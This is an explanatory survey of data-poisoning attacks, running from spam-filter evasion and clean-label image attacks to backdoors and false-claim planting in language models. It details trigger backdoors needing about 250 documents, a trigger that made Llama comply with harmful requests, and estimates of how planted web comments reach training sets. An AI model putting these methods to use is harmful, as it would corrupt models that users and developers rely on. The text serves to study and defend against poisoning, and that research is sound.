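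### Two attacks on POPFile

Early attacks on learning spam filters changed only the spam. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, described two ways of beating it at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. The first was to pad a spam message with random words, hoping that some were ones the filter associated with legitimate mail. Only 0.04% of the padded messages got through.

The second attack used feedback. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which quotes a BBC report, Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each with a fixed number of random words added. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add.

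A spammer can get this feedback from a web bug, a tiny image stored on the spammer's server. When the recipient opens the email, the mail program fetches the image, and the spammer learns that the message arrived. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, the programmer Jeff Atwood concluded that spammers could use Bayesian filters to defeat Bayesian filters, so he was glad that Microsoft's Outlook Express had begun to block images from unknown senders.

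Even with web bugs, the attack was impractical. It took 10,000 emails to learn which words worked on one person's filter, so a spammer with a million addresses would have to send ten billion. The evidence is rather thin, since both accounts are short second-hand summaries of a talk. But the method is easy to understand, and it resembles later attacks that use a substitute model.

Both attacks were evasion, because neither changed what POPFile had learned, though people often call this kind of padding "Bayesian poisoning". Padding becomes poisoning only if the recipient marks the padded message as spam and the filter trains on it, which raises the spam count of every innocent word in the message. Four years later, Nelson and colleagues made this side effect the purpose of their attack.

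### How SpamBayes scores an email

The SpamBayes filter gives each word w a score:

score(w) = H × s(w) / (H × s(w) + S × h(w))

H and S are the numbers of legitimate and spam emails in the training set, and h(w) and s(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The formula is the same as the small firm's calculation with equal prior odds. For "invoice" after the attack, it gives 100 × 52 / (100 × 52 + 150 × 20), or 63%.

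SpamBayes then moves the score towards a preset value, and moves it furthest for words that occur in few training emails. To classify a message, it takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them into a message score

I = (1 + A − B) / 2

where A is close to 1 if the words taken together look like spam, and B is close to 1 if they look legitimate. If the evidence is weak or strongly contradictory, A and B are about equal and the score is near one half. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if its score is at most 0.15 and as spam if it is above 0.9. It labels everything in between "unsure". Nelson and colleagues count an "unsure" verdict on a legitimate email as nearly as bad as a wrong one, because the user either misses the email or has to search another folder for it.

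They point out two properties of this rule that make the adversary's task simple. Adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises, so an extra word can only help the attack. An adversary who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word they can, which is the dictionary attack. If they know which email they want to block, they need only the words in that email, and this is the focused attack.

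### The dictionary attack

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and the adversary adds 101 emails that each contain a whole dictionary. Ignoring the adjustment for rare words, the attack has the following effect on words that no honest spam contains:

| Legitimate emails that contain the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 9% |
| 100 | 0% | 50% |
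| 10 | 0% | 91% |

Common words keep most of their value as evidence, but rare words switch from indicating legitimate mail to indicating spam. An ordinary business email contains many words that are rare in the mail as a whole, so it can lose much of the evidence that it is legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on messages from the energy company Enron with spam added. They assumed that the adversary could write the body of an email but not its header, and that the victim would always label the attack emails as spam. With a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, they compared three word lists:

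- The Aspell list, an English dictionary of 98,568 words, did the least damage of the three.
- The 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet discussions did much more, because they included slang and common misspellings. With 1% of the training messages, this attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate email.
- A simulated "optimal" attack with every possible word soon made the filter mark all legitimate email as spam. No real adversary could send such an email, so it serves as an upper limit.

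The adversary's dictionary emails made up 1% of the training messages but more than three quarters of the words. Nelson and colleagues report that at 2% of messages, these emails contained about seven times as many words as all the honest mail together, so at 1% they contained about three and a half times as many.

This largely explains how the attack could do so much more harm than a 1% adversary could to a learner that minimises its errors. Such a learner counts each email as at most one error, however long it is, whereas in SpamBayes one email can add to the spam counts of 90,000 words. Limiting email length would have weakened the attack, though Nelson and colleagues expected that an adversary could adapt to checks on email size.

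### The focused attack

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues used an inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam, and picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. In their example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor can't know exactly what a rival's bid will say, but can guess the names of the rival's company, products and staff.

In the tests, the adversary guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and sent emails that contained the correct guesses. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the verdict changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed adversary could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. (The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but they are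 6% of 5,000.)

Although the other 70% of the words still count in the email's favour, 30% are enough because an attack email raises the scores of the words in it much more than it lowers the scores of the rest. Take a word that occurs in 10 legitimate and 10 spam emails, with a score of 50%. After 300 attack emails, its score rises to 97% if the emails contain the word. If they don't, it falls only to 47%, because the word now occurs in a slightly smaller share of all spam, so a wrong guess does the adversary little harm.

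With only 20 targets, each percentage is a rough estimate. The attack on one email needed a larger share of the messages than the dictionary attack did, but far fewer words. Its advantage is that the rest of the victim's mail arrives as usual.

### How true examples can cause a false answer

The emails used to attack SpamBayes were correctly labelled as spam, so both attacks were clean-label poisoning. Such examples can also mislead a classifier that makes no errors on its training data.

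Suppose a spam filter uses only the share of capital letters in an email. In its training data, the highest share in a legitimate email is 40% and the lowest in a spam email is 60%, so its cut-off is halfway between them, at 50%. The correct cut-off is 45%, with all legitimate email below it and all spam above it. A spammer wants to deliver a message with 51% capitals, which the filter would block. They first send a harmless email with 44% capitals, which the recipient correctly marks as legitimate. This moves the cut-off to 52%, halfway between 44% and 60%, so the filter lets the spam through.

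The spammer can cause errors only in the gap between 40% and 60%, no matter how many true examples they send, because the honest emails determine how the classifier labels everything outside it. More honest training emails narrow this gap. With 1,000 of them, typically only about 0.2% of future mail would fall inside it.

That is reassuring for a filter with one feature. With thousands of features, many different rules can fit the training data perfectly, and they may give conflicting labels to far more inputs. An adversary can then target almost any one of these inputs while the classifier still labels nearly everything else correctly.

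### Pictures that collide

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers in this way. They first retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, as Koh and Liang had done. The earlier layers turn each picture into 2,048 numbers, which serve as its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between the two classes.

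Suppose the adversary wants the classifier to mistake a particular picture of a fish, t, for a dog. They start with a picture of a dog, b, and look for an altered picture p:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for x. The first term makes the altered picture's features resemble those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between the two. The result still looks like a dog, so an honest expert labels it "dog", but the last layer receives almost the same input as it would for the fish.

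When the designer retrains the last layer, the boundary has to move to put the altered dog on the dog side. The fish has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. The adversary never alters the picture of the fish. They need to know the pretrained network, which is often public, but not the other training pictures.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment for 1,099 target pictures, each time altering one of the 1,801 training pictures. Every attack succeeded, and the classifier's median confidence in its wrong answer was 99.6%. Its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

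The task was unusually favourable to the adversary. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so training could always find weights that fitted every picture, including the altered one. Shafahi and colleagues say that an adversary can't generally expect to succeed every time.

### When the whole network retrains

A single altered picture failed to mislead the classifier when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network on the CIFAR-10 pictures. In one test, they altered a picture of a frog so that its features matched those of an aeroplane. Retraining changed the early layers so that the altered picture's features looked like a frog's again. The boundary between the two classes did not move, and the network still classified the aeroplane correctly.

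To make the altered pictures harder to separate from the target, the researchers then laid a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, over each of about 50 different pictures. Retraining could no longer find features that distinguished the target from all of them, so it moved the target towards the wrong class along with the altered pictures. With 50 altered pictures, about 60% of attempts to have a bird classified as a dog succeeded.

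The choice of target also mattered. The attack succeeded 53% of the time on aeroplanes picked at random, and 70% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. A picture unlike the others in its class has fewer similar, unpoisoned training images to keep its classification correct.

These 50 pictures are less clearly "clean" than the single altered dog, because each one contains a faint bird or aeroplane. Shafahi and colleagues think a person labelling CIFAR-10 pictures would seldom notice it, but those pictures are tiny and blurred. A watermark of the same strength might be easier to see in a large photograph. The retrained network started from the weights the adversary had used to design the pictures, which made the attack easier.

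Later attacks did not need some of these advantages. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, noted that existing clean-label attacks assumed complete knowledge of the victim's model, and designed altered pictures that also worked on networks the adversary had not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated, for deep networks, the two-level calculation that Biggio and colleagues had used on support vector machines. It reported the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from random starting weights.

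That result weakens the earlier view that deep networks resist poisoning, at least for attacks that aim at one chosen picture.

### Backdoors

An adversary who uses colliding pictures has to choose the target before training. A backdoor lets them choose later, as long as they can put the trigger into the input.

The small firm's filter can acquire a backdoor from ten harmless emails. Suppose each email contains the same three nonsense words, and the recipient correctly marks them all as legitimate. To avoid probabilities of zero, the filter adds two imaginary emails to each class for every word, one containing the word and one without it. Each nonsense word then appears in 11 of 112 legitimate emails and 1 of 102 spam emails, so each one that a new email contains divides the odds that the email is spam by about ten.

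The filter treats the three words as independent evidence, although they come from the same ten emails. Together they divide the odds that a message is spam by about 1,000. A message that the filter would have rated 99% likely to be spam is now rated 9% likely, and goes to the inbox. The spam probability for "invoice" has only moved from 9% to 10%. The firm could test its filter on any amount of honest mail without finding the backdoor, because no honest email contains the nonsense words.

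Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a false association can be planted in a neural network. Customers who can't afford to train a network may pay a cloud service to do it or adapt one that someone else has trained. A dishonest supplier could plant the association by training the network on mislabelled pictures that contain a trigger. They built such a network for handwritten digits, then another for a more realistic task. They report that a network with this kind of backdoor can match the best performance on the customer's own data and still misclassify inputs chosen by the attacker.

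The supplier in this scenario controls the entire training process, but an attacker can plant a backdoor with less control. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Chen and others that used only about 50 training examples. An outsider who can get a few pictures into a dataset may therefore be able to plant the kind of backdoor that Gu and colleagues feared from a supplier.

A backdoor is most useful to someone who expects to submit their own inputs to the system. A spammer can put the nonsense trigger words in every message, and a malware author can put a trigger in their own program. The contractor who wants to block a rival's bid can't use a backdoor, because the rival writes the bid.

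### Artists against image generators

In the attacks so far, the adversary wanted to get past a security system or harm a competitor. Artists have a different reason to mislead a learning system. Image generators, which produce pictures from written requests called prompts, learn from very large numbers of captioned pictures. Their developers collected many of these pictures from the web without a licence. *Nightshade* (2023) describes how artists can alter their pictures so that a generator trained on them learns a wrong concept.

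The method resembles the collision attack. An altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, and its caption says "dog", but its features resemble those of another animal. If a generator learns from enough of these pictures, it produces the wrong animal when asked for a dog. *Nightshade* calls such attacks "prompt-specific" because they aim to spoil the response to particular prompts rather than the whole generator.

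Attacking a single prompt takes far fewer altered pictures than the size of the training set suggests. Suppose a developer collects a billion pictures, of which 10,000 have captions that mention a particular breed of dog. If artists add 500 altered pictures of that breed, they make up one in two million pictures overall but nearly 5% of those from which the generator learns about the breed. Attacking the word "dog" would take far more altered pictures, because the training set contains so many unaltered pictures of dogs.

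*Nightshade* claims to demonstrate that the attack is feasible in practice, and presents it as a first step towards attacks that may be more powerful. The claim is about what can happen when a generator trains on altered pictures, so it is not evidence that any company's generator has gone wrong because of them.

Artists may not be able to cause such a failure. The altered features have to fool the developer's network, which the artists can't inspect, and Suciu and colleagues found that poisoning can become much less effective when the adversary's substitute model differs from the real one. Resizing or compressing the pictures might erase part of the change. A developer may also have older, unaltered copies of the same pictures, or enough other pictures of the same subject to outweigh the altered ones. None of this proves that the method fails, but showing that it succeeds would require a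 test on a working commercial generator.

The method might help artists even if it rarely spoils a generator. *Nightshade* suggests that such tools could encourage developers and picture owners to negotiate licences. A developer who can't tell altered pictures from ordinary ones has to pay for checks or accept some risk, and either could make licensed pictures more attractive. But this depends on developers taking the threat seriously, which they may not do if they doubt that the method works.

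### Attempts on Gmail's spam filter

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence of deliberate poisoning comes from companies that run large filters. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

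This attack needs false labels, unlike the one on the small firm's invoices. Suppose 40 of the firm's 100 spam emails mention "pills" and none of its legitimate emails does. If spammers get 50 adverts for pills into the training set with the label "legitimate", the word's spam probability falls from 100% to 55%. Gmail learns from far more mail, which would explain why the spammers had to work on such a large scale.

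Bursztein is a first-hand source with access to data that outsiders don't have, so his account is good evidence that the attempts took place. But it is a short overview on his own website rather than a technical report, and nobody outside Google appears to have checked it. He does not say how many false reports the spammers made or whether they changed what Gmail let through. Google also combined several classifiers with a system that rates senders' reputations, so a shift in one classifier would not necessarily have changed which emails were blocked.

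In the same article, Bursztein describes attacks that use false reports to get legitimate content punished. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in two app stores. This was an attempt to corrupt data, but it is not clear evidence that anyone misled a classifier, since an app's ranking can fall just because its average rating does.

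### The ransomware copies on VirusTotal

The evidence of an effect is more specific in the VirusTotal case, though it is open to more than one reading. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, includes the case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists four steps:

1. Someone obtained metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code.
2. They used it to turn one sample of a common type of ransomware into many "mutant" variants.
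3. They uploaded the variants to VirusTotal, which shares suspicious files with security companies.
4. Several companies began to classify the variants as that type of ransomware, even though most of them would not run.

Researchers at the security company McAfee discovered the variants after noticing an unusual rise in reports of the ransomware. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the variants shared 74% to 98% of their code and all had the same compile time, the recorded time when a program was built. This is strong evidence that they came from a single original.

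The ransomware case is weaker evidence of poisoning. MITRE states that the variants poisoned the dataset that detectors use to recognise the ransomware. But even a detector that wasn't trained on the variants might flag a file that shares 90% of its code with known ransomware, whether or not the file runs. Establishing poisoning would require showing that training on the variants changed how a detector classified other files, for instance by making it block a harmless program or miss a working copy of the ransomware. Neither MITRE's four steps nor the AVID entry reports such a change.

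The two catalogues both rely on McAfee's findings, so they are not independent evidence. They also do not establish who uploaded the variants or why. An adversary might have wanted to make detectors less reliable, but somebody testing metame could have produced the same files.

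## Teaching false claims to language models

The earlier attacks targeted spam filters and image classifiers, which picked from a short list of classes, so an adversary could only make them pick the wrong one. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text, so an adversary can try to make it produce a particular false statement. A few hundred documents planted in the training data have been enough to make models produce nonsense when a prompt contains a trigger. There is less evidence that planted web text can make a finished chatbot state a falsehood the adversary has chosen.

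### Why the objective ignores truth

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which a program runs through billions of tokens of text and adjusts the model to give a high probability to whichever token comes next. The objective is to minimise the average of

−ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

This penalty is zero if the model gave the next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It is calculated the same way whether or not the text is true.

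Suppose the small firm's rival, whose invoice delivery service is called Alder, wants language models to recommend it. The web has 40 pages with the words "the best invoice service is", and half of them continue with "Alder" and half with its competitor "Birch". The rival publishes 60 more pages that continue with "Alder". If a model gives "Alder" the probability p and "Birch" the rest, its average penalty on the 100 pages is

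−0.8 × ln p − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.8, which is Alder's share of the pages. It is 0.50 there, compared with 0.69 for a model that treats the two services equally. Training therefore pushes the model towards the rival's view, even if neither service is better.

Only honest material on the same subject dilutes the planted pages, as with altered pictures of one breed of dog. If the web had 2,000 honest pages comparing the two services, again evenly split, the same 60 planted pages would raise Alder's probability only from 50% to 51.5%.

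A real model uses the same parameters for all of its text rather than keeping a separate count for every phrase, so it may miss a rare pattern or extend a common one to sentences it has never met. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training data by how often each claim occurs, or lean towards sources that look trustworthy. Both tendencies often help true claims indirectly, but an adversary can repeat a false claim and make its source look respectable.

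After pretraining, developers train the model on example conversations so that it answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. A planted claim has to survive this stage, called instruction tuning, to reach anyone who uses the chatbot.

### About 250 documents, whatever the model's size

Earlier experiments on pretraining measured the poisoning budget as a share of the training text. If an attack needs a fixed share, it becomes harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion.

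Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned or on their number. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with different amounts of clean text.

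The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty in the training objective. A perplexity of 10 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of even choices among ten tokens. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably garbled.

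With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 for models of every size. With 100, the researchers saw no successful attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up a very different share of each training set:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
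| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The calculation for "Alder" suggests why the share mattered so little. Honest pages don't contain the trigger, so random tokens follow it wherever it occurs, however large the training set is. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates, because attacks needed more planted examples when many of them fell in the same batch. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text in their training sets.

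The result held for other kinds of behaviour too. The researchers took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples between 0.1% and 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model was trained on. To test later training, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open chatbot model from Meta, on examples in which a trigger led it to comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

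These models learned to produce random tokens after a phrase nobody else uses, not to repeat a false claim about vaccines, invoices or anything else. Honest text competes with a false claim about a real subject but not with a made-up trigger. A rival who wants every user to hear that Alder is best might therefore need far more than 250 documents, and the experiments do not show how many.

Souly and colleagues also state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic instruction and safety training. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text alone, the effect slowly weakened. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which backdoors that made models produce nonsense survived later training, but the largest models in that study were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Even 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial chatbot,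 so applying the constant number to the largest systems is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one because no trend appeared over a 20-fold range of model sizes.

### General damage depends on the share

An adversary who wants a model to get worse at everything has no trigger to separate the planted text from the rest. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

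Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the adversary's share of the data falls. Halder and colleagues prove that for a smooth objective it should normally be 2. For example, if a learner is estimating an average and a share ε of its data lies at a distance d from the true average, the estimate moves by ε × d, and the mean squared error on clean data rises by ε² × d². Doubling the planted share therefore quadruples the damage. The same holds for any learner that starts at the minimum of a smooth objective, because the objective is nearly flat close to that point.

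In the experiments, the exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples. If much of the useful information lies in a few extreme examples, limiting their influence protects the learner from planted data but also loses information. The best limit depends on how much of the data is planted, which breaks the smoothness that the proof for an exponent of 2 relies on.

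They solved a simplified model of this trade-off exactly. In it, the chance that an example's value exceeds t is t^(−q), so a small q means extreme values are common. If the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If the data become plentiful first, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1.

The difference is large when an adversary can plant only a little text. Cutting the planted share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000 if a is 2, 100 if a is 1, and only 10 if a is ½. Small amounts of bad text may therefore do more general harm than smooth theory predicts. But the simplified model is a form of linear regression, and Halder and colleagues present its connection to language models as a hypothesis with some numerical support.

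Their law is compatible with the constant number of 250 planted documents because it describes average quality on clean text, and because they used larger planted shares than Souly and colleagues. Souly's models still produced coherent text when the trigger was absent. A tiny share of planted text can determine what follows one unusual phrase without noticeably affecting anything else.

### Planted preferences between brands

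Making a model prefer one well-known brand to another resembles teaching it a false claim more closely than making it produce gibberish does, because ordinary text also discusses the brands. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They planted short questions and answers that backed the preferred company with claims about things such as safety, cost or comfort.

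Researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then tuned them on clean conversations. To score a model, they compared the probability it gave to a statement favouring one company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference scores about 50%. After pretraining, the largest model scored 52.5% without planted text and 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of its training tokens, a shift of 19 percentage points. After instruction tuning, the shift was 2.6 points.

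| Parameters | Shift before tuning, 0.001% planted | Shift before tuning, 0.1% planted | Shift after tuning, 0.001% planted | Shift after tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest share of planted text, larger models shifted more before tuning. Their training data also contained more planted text, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a share of 0.001%, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest on about 520,000.

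The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% planted text and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were both trained on between 250,000 and 300,000 planted tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. This suggests that the number of planted examples may matter more than their share of the training data for preferences too. The match is rough, though, since two other models trained on between 500,000 and 600,000 planted tokens shifted by 16.0 and 11.2 points.

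Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. Planting a hundred times as much text made no clear difference to the shift that remained in the largest model. Graf and colleagues tested only 20 held-out statements for each pair of companies, so a remaining shift of two or three points may be partly due to chance. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before tuning and not at all afterwards.

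These scores compare probabilities for prepared statements. They do not measure how often a chatbot would recommend Citroën to someone who wants a car, which is what an advertiser would care about. A commercial developer would also use a much larger model and more elaborate tuning. Less of the planted preference would survive in a larger model if the trend with size continued, but the models tested are too small to establish that it would.

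### How much planted text reaches a training set

An outsider cannot put text straight into a company's training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that someone posts in the comments on a web page would get there. They call the method HalfLife, and it multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

- Of 181,857 pages that they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, 3.4% had comments.
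- When they put planted text in place of existing comments in saved copies of pages, the program that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of it.
- Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived extraction.

The product, about 0.13%, is the chance that one attempted insertion ends up in the training set, averaged over all pages, including the great majority with no comments. It is not the share of the training set that an adversary would control. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to one open training set, but an adversary would affect that many only by attempting an insertion on every page.

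They estimate that each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success, so getting the 250 documents used in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts. They consider that practical for someone with automated tools, but the attack may be harder than this suggests. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents.

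Planting the preferences would take far more text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 52 million tokens, or about a million comments. At the estimated chance of inclusion, getting that many comments into the training data would take around 800 million attempts. Even the lowest share in the experiments would take about eight million attempts.

All of these figures come from simulation. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites because doing so could have harmed the people who use them. Their estimate counts all pages that show comments, including some that may be protected against automated posting. It also relies on the filters of a single open training set, Dolma 3, and commercial developers may filter differently. Graf and colleagues did rule out automated advertisements as a route. The archived page contains only an empty space where the advertisement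 would load, so its text almost never reaches such a training set.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, and whether planted text survives this depends partly on its type. In one test, rewriting made strings of gibberish ineffective, but about two thirds of the planted brand claims kept their meaning. Gibberish behind a trigger is easy to teach but also easy to remove. A false claim in ordinary prose is more likely to survive rewriting, though it may then have to compete with honest text.

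### Medical misinformation

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues planted plainly false medical claims in text used to train language models. One fabricated article was on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, and found more than 14 million references to them in The Pile, a public collection of training text. They had GPT-3.5, an older chatbot model, write false articles on these topics, then trained models on copies of The Pile in which the false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields.

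The resulting models produced more misinformation on the chosen topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. The researchers then lowered the share of false data to find out how little was enough to increase harmful content. Their main result, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate.

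At the same share, TechSpot instead reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. The two figures may measure different things, since the 4.8% is an increase and the 7% is a total. Neither article gives the error rate for a model trained on the original text. The 7% is hard to interpret without that rate, because an unpoisoned model also makes medical mistakes. An increase of 4.8% is a concern in medicine, but it does not support Tangermann's statement that the whole model "falls apart".

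The experiments used models trained on the altered copies of The Pile, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, describes the attack as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The researchers did not attack LLaMA 2, but they estimated that attacking its 70-billion-parameter version would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

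That estimate assumes the planted share stays at 0.001%. LLaMA 2 learned from two trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the smaller model, so it would need 20 times as many articles. If false claims behaved like the gibberish backdoor, 2,000 articles might be enough for both models. This is still an open question, and the answer greatly affects how vulnerable the biggest systems are.

Instruction tuning and carefully worded prompts did not repair the medical models, though in the other experiment tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences. The two experiments used different claims, models and measures of harm, so they do not establish when later training removes a planted claim.

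Standard tests did not detect the damage, just as overall accuracy does not show that a spam filter loses one chosen email. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exam-style questions.

The researchers proposed checking each answer against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations such as which drug treats which disease. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph contains the relation the answer asserts. According to NYU Langone, the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation.

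That figure is the check's sensitivity, which does not account for false alarms. If 1% of answers were harmful and the check also flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only about one flagged answer in twelve would be harmful. A fixed graph may also flag a correct finding that is too recent to be in it. One advantage of the check is that it does not depend on how the false claim got into the model. TechSpot notes that training text already contains plenty of ordinary misinformation, and that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, includes outdated treatments. These are examples of dataset bias because no adversary planted them.

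### Whether a planted claim enters into reasoning

A model that has learned to repeat a false sentence does limited harm if its other answers stay correct. Suppose someone plants text with the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model might give the wrong temperature when asked directly but still use 350°F in a recipe. If it also uses 450°F in the recipe and to work out how long an oven will last, it is drawing false conclusions from the planted claim.

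Slocum and colleagues tested for this difference. They use the term "belief depth" for how much a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining, and they can measure this without deciding whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot model. Some were quite plausible claims about recent events, while others contradicted basic science, for example by replacing the inverse square law of gravity with an inverse cube law.

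For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the chatbot model on both. They compared this method with stating the claim in a prompt, and with editing the model's parameters directly. Then they set tasks in which the claim mattered but the question did not mention it:

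| Kind of task | Example for the claim about cakes |
|---|---|
| Practical work | Write the code for a smart oven |
| A question about a consequence | Describe the safety rules for heat in a commercial bakery |
| A rough calculation | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |

After training on the documents, the model usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, except in practical tasks that involved the most blatant falsehoods. The effects sometimes extended to distantly related questions, as when the false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Putting the claim in the prompt had similar effects on these tasks, but editing the model directly mostly failed.

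This is good evidence that a model can use a planted claim in its reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out each consequence unaided, because the documents were based on a detailed description of a world where the claim was true, and that description included some of the claim's implications. The practical tasks are stronger evidence of this, since computer code for an oven looks nothing like a news article or a textbook.

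The false claims planted by the documents were also hard to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. This only slightly reduced the share of false answers. When a second model pointed out contradictions over four rounds of debate, the trained model mostly kept defending the planted claim. Allowing another model, Qwen3-32B, to reason longer before answering did not consistently help either. The model rarely changed its answer once it had settled on one in its reasoning.

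Claims that the researchers put only in the prompt were much easier to overturn. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its researchers trained models to treat claims listed in the prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models abandoned the claims under repeated challenges more readily than models trained on documents about those claims.

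The blatantly false claims were also less stable after document training. The model trained on an altered law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated it. The model had learned both versions, and the form of the question affected which one it used.

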